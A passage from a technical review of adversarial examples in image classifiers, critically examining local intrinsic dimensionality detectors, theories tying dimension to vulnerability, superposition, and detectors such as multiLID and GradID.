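As a simplified example of LID there, suppose a batch has ten images in each cluster, with images 0.01 apart within a cluster and √2 (about 1.41) apart between clusters. With k = 20, a natural image has nine neighbours at 0.01 and eleven at 1.41, so its estimated LID is 0.45.

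A low-confidence Carlini–Wagner example only just fools the network, so the original class and the wrong class may both have a probability near 0.5. The example is then about 0.71 from every image in either class's cluster, and the 20 images in these two clusters are its nearest neighbours. If their distances are on average 1% below the largest of them, the estimated LID is about 100, which cannot be a true dimension because the layer has only nine. Even if chance leaves only 18 images in the two clusters, so that two neighbours come from another cluster 1.22 away, the estimate is 2.0, more than four times that of the natural image.

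In this example, the neighbours of the adversarial point come from two classes, as Ma and colleagues proposed. But each class is almost a single point, so the neighbours hardly span a high-dimensional region. The estimate is high because the network gives two classes similar scores, and an ambiguous natural photograph would get a high estimate too. The team could not have seen this in their experiment because they had discarded every natural image that the network misclassified. Including those images as a fourth group would help show whether LID responds to attacks or to uncertain classifications in general.

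The calculation also predicts that a high-confidence attack should be harder to detect at this layer, because it would move the point into the wrong class's cluster, where the estimated LID would be about 0.4, much like that of a natural image. This agrees with *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018), which found that LID-based results were very sensitive to attack confidence, and poor for adversarial examples made against a different network.

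Close class probabilities at the softmax layer cannot explain all the results. BIM with 50 steps pushes images far past the decision boundary, yet LID detected it with an AUC of 99.78%, so earlier layers probably contributed. The version of BIM that stops at the first error had one of the lowest AUCs, even though it should leave the class probabilities close and so be easy to detect. Its steps may have been large enough to carry many images well past the boundary.

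### Repeating the comparison on newer networks

Several teams have applied LID to modern networks since 2024, mostly to benchmark detectors rather than to test the claim about dimension. No one seems to have repeated the full comparison with noise of equal size and separate results for each layer.

*ViTGuard* ran the LID detector on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. On CIFAR-10 with 16-pixel patches, the AUC was 93% for the fast gradient method, 83% for PGD and only 68% for Carlini–Wagner. This order is nearly the reverse of that in 2018, when LID detected Carlini–Wagner examples almost perfectly. The AUC for Carlini–Wagner was also low on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 (74%) and Tiny ImageNet (68%). Besides using a different type of network, *ViTGuard* enlarged the images and changed the attack settings. Still,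 the strongest result of 2018 clearly does not hold for every network and attack setting.

The closest repeat is *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It estimated LID layer by layer against batches of natural images in CLIP, ALBEF and TCL, three models that relate images to text. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8/255. *GeoDetect* compared clean inputs with adversarial ones but did not include a group of noisy images. On one version of CLIP, the detector's AUC was above 99% on all five image classification datasets.

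A much simpler score, the average distance to the ten nearest natural embeddings (the model's final vectors for each image), matched or exceeded LID on this model in every classification test. On ImageNet, for example, the AUC was 99.65% for distance and 99.31% for LID under an attack on the image alone. If distance alone separates the groups this well, LID's success is weak evidence about dimension. For CLIP, the team also used 100 neighbours from a batch of 128, so their estimates describe most of the batch rather than a local neighbourhood.

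LID detected some attacks on ALBEF better than distance did. ALBEF has an additional network that combines the image with the text. When the attacker targeted the combined representation on ImageNet, the AUC was 79% for LID and 52% for distance. But the comparison was uneven, because the LID detector used many layers, including the output of the combining network, while the distance score used only the output of the image encoder. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average in units of the data's variation, reached 81% from the image encoder alone.

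Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute the signal to displacement. They prove that if an adversarial embedding lies more than three times the maximum distance allowed for clean embeddings from the manifold, it is on average farther than a clean embedding from a random clean embedding. This condition assumes much of the conclusion, but they also tested the explanation on CLIP. Adversarial embeddings varied more in directions in which clean embeddings vary little, and the top ten principal directions of the clean data reconstructed them less accurately.

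Detection scores are much lower when the attacker also optimises against the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), LID had an average AUC of about 65% on another version of CLIP under such attacks, compared with 69% to 73% for Mahalanobis distance.

Counting the active features in each layer gives some support to the idea that adversarial activations are more complex. A feature here is roughly a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) made this comparison in a ResNet18 image classifier. PGD examples activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images through most of the network and 2.8 times as many in the last group of layers. Fast gradient examples activated about 1.3 times as many in the early layers but almost the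 same number as clean images in the last group. The late jump for PGD resembles the late rise in LID. But the number of active features doesn't measure the dimension of the region around an activation, since a set of activations could share a large group of active features and still vary in only a few directions.

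## Testing whether high dimension makes a network easier to fool

A difference in dimension between adversarial and natural activations could be a side effect of the attack. Some researchers make a stronger claim, that high dimension helps make networks vulnerable. They mean at least three things by "dimension": the intrinsic dimension of the data around a natural input, the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions of the data, and the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. Each can change while the others stay the same, so the evidence for each has to be assessed separately.

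### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

The first theorem linking LID to vulnerability concerns a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no layers or weights and gives an input the label of the closest training example. To fool it, an attacker can pick a training example from another class and move the input straight towards that example until it is the closest one. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2016), Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues worked out how far the input has to move.

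Let x be the input and z its k-th nearest neighbour among n data points. The attacker moves x a fraction δ of the way to z, where δ is less than one half. The theorem states that z becomes the nearest neighbour, on average over random samples of data, if n is large enough and δ is larger than

1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

where LID is the local intrinsic dimensionality at x. The theorem assumes Euclidean distance and an LID that exists and varies continuously around x. For the hundredth nearest neighbour, the formula gives these thresholds:

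| LID at the input | Share of the distance to the 100th neighbour |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41% |
| 50 | 19% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The theorem says nothing about the hundredth neighbour when LID is below about 15, because the threshold is then more than one half.

The proof uses two balls. Draw a ball around x with a radius u at which it contains half a data point on average, and a ball around z with a radius w at which it does the same. Together they contain at most one data point on average. Let v be the distance from x to z, and let y be the input after the move. Amsaleg and colleagues show that if

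δ ≥ (v² − u²) / (v² − u² + w²)

then the ball around y that just reaches z fits inside the other two. It therefore contains at most one data point on average, which makes z the nearest neighbour of y.

The ratio of the balls' radii depends on LID. The ball of radius v around x contains k points on average and the ball of radius u contains half a point, so the power law gives u/v = (2k)^(−1/LID). With enough data, z is so close to x that w is approximately u, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − u²/v², the threshold in the theorem. When LID is high, u is close to v, so all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance and a small move is enough to change which one is closest.

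The threshold is a fraction of the distance to z, and that distance usually grows with dimension. For normally distributed data in m dimensions, distances between points grow roughly as √m, while the threshold falls roughly as 1/m. The length of the perturbation therefore falls only as 1/√m.

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the theorem on normally distributed data with 2 to 1,000 dimensions and up to a billion points. The necessary perturbation shrank as the dimension rose and as they added points. They then used a billion image descriptors (lists of 128 numbers that summarise small patches of an image) and 10,000 test points. Only 22 of the test points needed a larger perturbation than the theorem predicts. They also tested activations from deep networks, using 1.28 million ImageNet images and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Inputs with a higher estimated LID again needed smaller perturbations, but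 the perturbation shrank more slowly than the theorem predicts. Amsaleg and colleagues attribute this to having too few images.

The correlation in real data arises partly because the LID estimate and the size of the move needed to change which neighbour is closest depend on the same ratios of distances. If the hundredth neighbour is hardly farther away than the first, the LID estimate is high, and a small move is enough to make the hundredth neighbour the closest.

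Later work extends the result to search systems, which return the items most similar to a query. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, showed that as intrinsic dimension rises, attackers need smaller perturbations to change the ranking of results, whether they move the query closer to a target or farther from it. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, derived the distribution of the perturbation needed from simple assumptions. This distribution matched six large datasets except for some outliers, which Furon attributes to violations of those assumptions.

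None of these proofs covers deep networks. The 2016 report conjectures that the same trend holds for them, because moving an input far enough towards a point of another class must take it into that class's region. That argument shows that an attack exists but puts no useful limit on its size. The theorem concerns LID at the natural input, before the attack, so the high LID that Ma and colleagues found at adversarial points is not evidence for it.

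### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar and colleagues proved a result about trained networks with only two layers. They attribute off-manifold attacks to the gap g = D − d between the ambient dimension D and the intrinsic dimension d.

Haldar and colleagues model the data as k clusters, each with one of two labels. A point starts as a d-dimensional signal near the centre of its cluster. A matrix then places the signal in D dimensions without changing any distances. Each cluster gets its own random shift, with variance τ² in every coordinate, and each point gets a little noise. They assume that the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and that training has converged.

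Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a network converges in direction to a solution in which every weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. Haldar and colleagues split each sum into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The signal has no perpendicular component, so the perpendicular part comes from the cluster shifts and the noise. On natural data, this part acts almost like an extra constant for each cluster. It doesn't reduce accuracy, but an attacker can change the network's output by moving the input perpendicular to the manifold.

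Their first theorem states that the trained network classifies a typical new point correctly with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−D/16). Their second theorem states that, with high probability, an off-manifold perturbation z fools the network at a size of at most

‖z‖₂ = O( d / (c√(k g τ²)) ) and ‖z‖∞ = O( d√(2 log 2g) / (c g τ) )

where c is the share of clusters that have the less common label and O(·) hides constant factors. Suppose the shifts keep the same total length as D grows, so that τ² shrinks as 1/D. The L2 bound then levels off, while the L∞ bound goes to zero. The attacker needs about the same total change but can spread it over more coordinates, so each coordinate changes less.

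This argument depends on the random shifts. Without them or the noise, the perpendicular part of the weights would be zero after convergence, however large the gap. The shifts also differ between clusters, so they carry information about the label. An empty dimension makes this network vulnerable only if the network has learned to use it.

Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a grey border to MNIST digits. The border raises the ambient dimension but leaves every distance between images unchanged, so it cannot change any neighbour-based estimate of intrinsic dimension. Wider borders made a convolutional network easier to fool under the L2 norm, and the effect levelled off, as the theory predicts. This is fairly direct evidence that vulnerability can rise while intrinsic dimension stays the same.

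They also trained ResNet18 classifiers to distinguish dogs from churches at three image sizes. Increasing the image size from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels multiplied the ambient dimension by 25, from 12,288 to 307,200, but raised the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension only from 28.9 to 31.3. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on natural images, but those trained on larger images were less robust to L∞ attacks.

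In a simulation with D fixed at 2,000, Haldar and colleagues found that raising the intrinsic dimension d made the network more robust. The length of the cluster centres grows with d, so extra dimensions move the classes farther apart. The nearest-neighbour theorem, which seems to contradict this result, does not assume that separation grows with dimension. The effect of extra intrinsic dimensions may therefore depend on whether they help to distinguish the classes.

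### Raising the resolution of images

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of ambient dimension on a much larger scale. The three tasks were identifying vegetable seeds, identifying dishes of food, and determining which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. They shrank high-resolution originals to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, which varied the number of dimensions from 12,288 to 480,000 while keeping the content the same.

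For each task and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the image before classifying it (JPEG compression and a denoising network). They attacked each of the 192 networks with small gradient steps, stopping at the first error, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

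The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each size, with the equivalent L2 length:

| Task | Squared change, 64 pixels | Squared change, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The squared change per pixel value fell by a factor of 6 to 23 on the larger images, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues take as evidence that adversarial examples become easier to make. But these images have 39 times as many pixel values, so the total L2 length of the change rose in all three tasks, and by that measure the most robust networks became harder to fool.

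The squared change per pixel value is probably the fairer measure, because enlarging two pictures also increases the L2 distance between them by a factor of about √39, or 6.2. Relative to the distances between images, the perturbations shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, so the effect is real but much smaller than it appears from the factors of 6 to 23.

Attackers can also aim for a particular wrong class, which takes a larger perturbation. On the food images, the squared change for a chosen class averaged 3.6 times that for any wrong class at the smallest size and 2.6 times at the largest. The ratio also fell for seeds, from 3.8 to 2.3, but rose slightly for image generators.

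The same study casts doubt on a popular theoretical explanation. Several theorems prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions because of the concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space. One such theorem assumes that the images of a class spread fairly evenly through the cube of all possible pixel values. It then gives a lower bound on the chance that an image has an adversarial example nearby:

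1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where n is the number of pixel values, γ is the permitted squared change per pixel value and U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If U stays bounded, the chance approaches 1 as n grows.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. The volume of the box shrank as exp(−λn), and for seeds, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. U must then grow at least as fast as exp(λn). The bound is useful only if πγ is larger than λ, but with γ at 10⁻⁴, πγ is only about 0.0003, so the bound is negative. The volumes are rough, because the team had to create tens of thousands of altered copies of the images in each class to fit the boxes, but λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to be useful.

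So adversarial examples can become easier to make in higher dimensions even where this theorem does not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this. They did not measure intrinsic dimension, so their results support only a link between vulnerability and ambient dimension.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that networks are easy to fool because this set has so many dimensions that every image is close to it. They collected up to a million samples from the set by gradient ascent from random noise, clipping pixel values to the valid range after each step.

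The participation ratio was about 10 for natural images of one CIFAR-10 class and 3,060 for the standard network. The TwoNN estimates were about 20 and at least 500. The standard network had 94.8% accuracy on natural images and 0% robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch between networks and people as exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

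If high-dimensional perceptual manifolds explain adversarial examples, more robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robustness with AutoAttack. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions by both measures. The trend is clear in the plots, but the researchers give no correlation coefficient. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a TwoNN estimate of about 150.

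The decline was uneven. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for horses, dogs and deer looked like the right animal, and the participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

The results on ImageNet were similar. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. More robust networks again had lower values. Salvatore and colleagues lowered the probability threshold to 0.8 for this test.

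They also studied CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. They counted an image as part of a text's perceptual manifold if the cosine was at least 0.6. At 32 × 32 pixels, the participation ratio was about 2,650 for both "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". At full size, it was above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and a control text of random letters gave a statistically indistinguishable result. Samples for both the real descriptions and the random letters looked like noise.

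CLIP's threshold is very strict. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The manifold for such a description therefore excludes ordinary photographs that fit it. It contains only unusually high-scoring inputs, so its dimension may not describe how CLIP handles normal images.

A similar problem affects the comparison between robust and standard networks. Robust networks give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on typical CIFAR-10 images, while standard networks often give it more than 95%. A fixed threshold of 0.9 therefore includes most of the inputs a standard network recognises, but only those on which a robust network is unusually confident.

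### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a high-dimensional manifold would be close to every image. They replace the manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the cube, and calculate its distance from another random point. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

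The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two independent random points in the cube averages 1/6 in each direction, and nothing reduces it in these D − d directions. In the other d directions combined, the two points are about √(d/6) apart, and only the part of this distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. They drew the semi-axes evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3, so the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, instead of 50. The formula's value is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, and a random point sticks out much farther along the ellipsoid's short axes than this suggests. Solving for the nearest point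 on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so the reported value is right.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows an L2 length of at most 1.7. An attacker therefore usually couldn't reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Distance can fall as dimension rises in this model, but that does not explain why real attacks are so small.

It also does not explain why today's most robust networks are still vulnerable. At a dimension of 250, the formula gives a squared distance of 470. Lowering the dimension to 10, the participation ratio of natural images, raises the squared distance to only 510, which increases the distance itself by about 4%. If the model were accurate, the most robust networks would already have almost all the protection a low dimension can give.

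The formula depends on size as well as dimension. An ellipsoid with R equal to 5 would have a squared distance of about 311, even though it extends in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio and TwoNN do not measure size. Shrinking every sample towards the centre by a factor of ten leaves both estimates unchanged but divides the volume by 10^3072, so a high dimension does not show that a set has a large volume. A set of thin threads running through the whole cube could also come close to every image while having almost no volume.

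Salvatore and colleagues measured distance directly, by recording how far each noise image had moved when it entered the manifold. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. These distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not find the shortest route. For the truck class, they also started from natural images of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them.

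### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

For the standard network, the samples had hardly moved from their starting points, which suggests that the measured dimension is mostly that of the starting noise. This can be checked with a short calculation. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the participation ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

A million samples of uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions would have a measured dimension of 3,063, and the figure for the standard CIFAR-10 network is about 3,060. In 150,528 dimensions, the same number of noise samples would measure about 131,000, and the figure for ResNet-50 is "over 130,000". The other statistics are also consistent with uniform noise, which has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction. Most eigenvalues of the standard networks' samples were around 0.1, and Salvatore and colleagues found that these samples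 had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

The control text of random letters supports the same conclusion. If CLIP's manifolds have the same dimension for a bedroom as for a string of random letters, the measured dimension probably depends more on the sampling method than on anything CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

Other starting points can give very different estimates. In an informal replication posted online, gradient ascent from images of a single uniform colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a TwoNN estimate of about 13. The true dimension is 3,072 in every case, so these figures are no more correct than 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues also started runs from natural images, which would have been a useful third comparison, but they report only the distances from those runs.

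The figure for people depends on a similar choice. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent what a person recognises as a cat, but people also recognise cats in noisy photographs. Adding independent noise to every pixel makes the set of recognisable images full-dimensional, however faint the noise. The participation ratio rises more gradually. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it only from 10 to about 13. Stronger noise around the object can raise it much further while leaving the object recognisable. In the same informal replication, this gave about 250 by both measures, which is as high as the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

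A fair comparison would sample both sets the same way, for example by starting from the same noise images and asking people to adjust them until they saw a cat. The noise would surely have to change far more for people to see a cat than for a standard network to classify it as one, so there is probably a large gap between people and networks, but its size in dimensions is unknown.

The sampling method could also produce the correlation with robustness. A robust network's output changes little when its input changes slightly, so gradient ascent has to move a noise image farther before the network becomes confident. Uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions has a total variance of 256. The standard networks' samples moved a squared distance close to zero, which leaves this noise almost intact. Samples from the manifolds of lowest dimension moved a squared distance of about 600, enough to swamp the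 noise with patterns the network responds to. The participation ratio would then fall because the network was robust, even if low dimension did nothing to make it robust.

Two other differences between the networks complicate the comparison. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the ascent, mostly for the more robust networks, so the sampling method varied with robustness. Networks at the top of the leaderboard also tend to use adversarial training, extra data and larger architectures. Any of these could affect robustness and measured dimension separately.

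Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional manifolds. This makes the correlation more interesting, but does not show that low dimension causes robustness. A direct test would be to train networks with a penalty on the dimension of their perceptual manifolds, without any adversarial examples, and measure their robust accuracy. If robust accuracy did not rise, low dimension would look more like a consequence of robustness than a cause.

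### Overlapping features

A rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise from a shortage of dimensions inside the network. A layer that has to represent more features than it has dimensions cannot give each feature a perpendicular direction, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, but activating one feature also slightly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that attackers exploit this interference.

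One test uses a task in which the right answer is always known. The input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network must compress the input into a small number of dimensions, m, and then recover the class. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if it changes the network's answer without changing which group has the largest sum.

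In the simplest version the network is linear, so the best attack has an exact formula. Let v_i be the direction in which the network stores input number i, and let v_a and v_b be the directions for the current class and the target class. Changing the input by δ raises the target's lead by Σ δ_i v_i·(v_b − v_a). For a given L2 length, the best choice is

δ_i ∝ v_i · (v_b − v_a)

If all classes have perpendicular directions, δ_i is zero for every input number that belongs to a third class, so the attacker can only raise the numbers in the target class's group and lower those in the current class's group. If the directions overlap, the attacker can also use numbers that belong to neither class.

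PGD attacks closely matched this formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random perturbations. A close match is expected, because PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient of the target's lead in a linear network. The match confirms the algebra but would also occur without superposition.

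Stevinson and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by changing the amount of overlap. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tried. They then fixed the number of dimensions at two and added classes. With a perturbation limit of 0.1 and independent input features, robust accuracy was 100% for two classes, 88% for four, 75% for six and 56% for eight. Accuracy without attacks stayed above 99%. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

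Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's stored directions together leaves every product v_i·(v_b − v_a) unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement up to a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions by training pairs of networks from different random starting points:

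| Features in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23 | 18% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 32% |
| Correlated across all classes | 0.88 | 94% |

Features that are often active together interfere least when a network keeps their directions apart, so correlations between features limit how the network can arrange them. Separately trained networks therefore end up with similar arrangements. Tramèr and colleagues had explained the transfer of attacks between networks by the large number of adversarial directions at each input. Here, attacks transferred well between networks with only two internal dimensions, because the networks arranged their features in the same way.

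Stevinson and colleagues also tested a more realistic network, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They froze it and replaced its final layer with a narrow bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, followed by a layer that produced the ten class scores. Narrower bottlenecks made the network less robust, even after adjusting for its lower accuracy on natural images, and made attacks transfer better between networks.

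This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial task. Accuracy on natural images fell from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two, so the narrowest network could barely do the task. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy does not correct for this, because when a network separates classes poorly, many of the inputs it classifies correctly also lie close to a decision boundary. The bottleneck is also artificial, so the experiment does not show how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

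The superposition and perceptual manifold explanations could both be true of the same network. They seem to conflict because networks in the superposition experiments became more vulnerable when they had fewer dimensions, but the bottleneck limits the dimension of activations, while perceptual manifolds are sets of inputs. Reducing the dimension of the activations leaves more input directions that do not affect the class at all, so a network could have very low-dimensional activations and class regions that extend a long way in thousands of input directions. The superposition experiments have the advantage that the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect, though mostly in very small networks.

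Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues trained another small network to add two whole numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. It learned to represent the numbers as sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, in perpendicular directions rather than in superposition, yet PGD could still fool it. The successful perturbations contained the same frequencies as the network's waves, and none of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies. For one sum, the researchers built an attack directly from these waves, without gradients. It succeeded with an L2 length of 0.22, close to the 0.17 that PGD needed.

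## Building a detector and testing it

Estimates of dimension could help detect attacks even if high dimension does not make networks vulnerable, because a detector only needs the estimates to differ between adversarial and natural inputs. The LID detector built by Ma and colleagues is the usual starting point, and later designs change either its features or the vectors it compares.

### From LID estimates to an alarm

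To check a new input x, the detector estimates the LID of x at each of the network's L layers against a batch of natural images, as in the layer-by-layer comparison. It then combines the L estimates into one score and flags x as adversarial if the score is above a threshold.

The list of L estimates is the input's feature vector. Logistic regression turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁·LID₁(x) + … + w_L·LID_L(x))))

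The detector learns the constant b and the weights w from labelled examples. Suppose it uses two layers, with b = −6 and weights of 0.1 and 0.5. A natural image with estimates of 20 and 4 scores 0.12, and an adversarial image with estimates of 21 and 10 scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

The detector's score is the probability that an input is adversarial only if attacks are as common in use as they were in training. In Ma and colleagues' training set, a third of the examples were adversarial and the rest were natural or noisy.

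A detector also needs a threshold. A lower one catches more attacks but flags more natural inputs. Most results for LID are reported as AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a high AUC does not show that a detector works well at the threshold in use.

The score also depends on which natural images are in the batch. Ma and colleagues got a higher peak AUC on Carlini–Wagner attacks with batches of 1,000 images than with batches of 100, but the larger batches required more computation.

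### multiLID: keeping the distances separate

An LID estimate averages the logarithms of k distance ratios, so two quite different neighbourhoods can get the same estimate. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, proposed keeping the terms separate. For each layer, their multiLID vector has the entries

multiLID_i(x) = −ln( d_i(x) / d_k(x) ), for i = 1 to k

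where d_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. The usual LID estimate is the inverse of the mean of these entries. Take one point with the entries 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and another with 0.375 four times and then 0. Both have a mean of 0.3 and an estimated LID of 3.3. But the first point has one neighbour much closer than the others, while the second has four at the same distance.

Lorenz and colleagues used 20 neighbours at each of 13 layers, which gives 260 features per image. The last feature for each layer is always zero, so only 247 can vary. They replaced logistic regression with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, because it can learn rules that a weighted sum cannot express. They trained a separate detector for each attack on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images.

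The detector's AUC was 100.0% for all six attacks tested, on two networks each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. LID estimates from the same layers did much worse on some attacks. For Carlini–Wagner examples, their AUC was 56% and 66% on the two CIFAR-100 networks and 62% on ImageNet.

The team also changed the features and the layers one at a time. The table gives the AUC in per cent for one CIFAR-10 network, with logistic regression throughout:

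| Features | Layers | Fast gradient | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 3 | 90.3 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| LID | 13 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| multiLID | 3 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| multiLID | 13 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement, so the random forest was hardly necessary here.

The success of multiLID is weak evidence about dimension. If the distances from a point to its neighbours follow a power law, the likelihood depends on them only through the sum of their logarithms, so that sum contains all the information the distances hold about the dimension at that layer. If keeping the logarithms separate improves detection, the detector is probably using departures from the power law.

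Lorenz and colleagues plotted one such difference for fast gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. The entries for the nearest neighbours were clearly higher for clean images, so clean images had relatively closer nearest neighbours. Displacement would produce this pattern, because an activation at height h above the natural data has no natural neighbour closer than h. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses the same features to recognise AI-generated images, so their use is not limited to adversarial regions.

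### How far to trust a perfect score

Lorenz and colleagues point out that they tested each attack separately, with fixed settings. They add that a real attacker might disguise the attack, and they do not claim to have solved detection. Their comparison also included no images with random noise, so a detector could score 100% just by recognising that an image had been altered.

The random forest kept working at every perturbation size tested, while logistic regression got worse as the perturbations shrank. Smaller perturbations should normally be harder to detect, so the random forest's result needs an explanation. The reference batch may be leaking information. If it contains the original of an attacked image, as in the pseudocode by Ma and colleagues, a tiny perturbation leaves the two very close together. The first multiLID entry is then huge, which a decision tree can easily detect. Repeating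 the test without the originals would show whether this explains the result.

The detectors did worse when the team trained them on one attack and tested them on another. On ImageNet, a logistic regression detector using ordinary LID estimates and trained on Carlini–Wagner examples had an AUC of 1.2% on BIM, 0.3% on PGD and 0.0% on AutoAttack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the detector ranked nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than the clean ones. The pattern of estimates that marked Carlini–Wagner examples was reversed for the other attacks. This counts against the suggestion by Ma and colleagues that the regions around different kinds of adversarial examples have similar dimensional properties.

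A random forest transferred better, but a high AUC did not guarantee accurate detection. A forest using LID estimates, trained on BIM and tested on Carlini–Wagner examples from ImageNet, had an AUC of 94.3% but an accuracy of 50.6%. It ranked the images well, but nearly all of them fell on the same side of the threshold it had learned from BIM. Detectors using multiLID features transferred well between similar attacks such as PGD and BIM, but not between the fast gradient method and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet.

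### GradID: measuring gradients

GradID, from Razmjoo and colleagues, is a detector based on their claim that adversarial inputs have loss gradients of lower intrinsic dimension. One version handles batches of inputs and another handles single inputs.

The batch version is for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared network on their own data and send gradients to a central server. The server estimates the dimension of each client's gradients and flags any client whose estimate differs too much from the estimate for a trusted natural set. Razmjoo and colleagues simulated one honest client and four malicious ones, each using a different attack, and report accuracy above 95% on SVHN. A client that altered only a few of its images would presumably be harder to detect.

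A single gradient has no dimension of its own, so the other version measures how much it disturbs a reference set:

1. Compute the loss gradients of a set of natural images, 50 in the SVHN experiment, and estimate their dimension.
2. Compute the gradient of the new input and add it to the set.
3. Estimate the dimension again.
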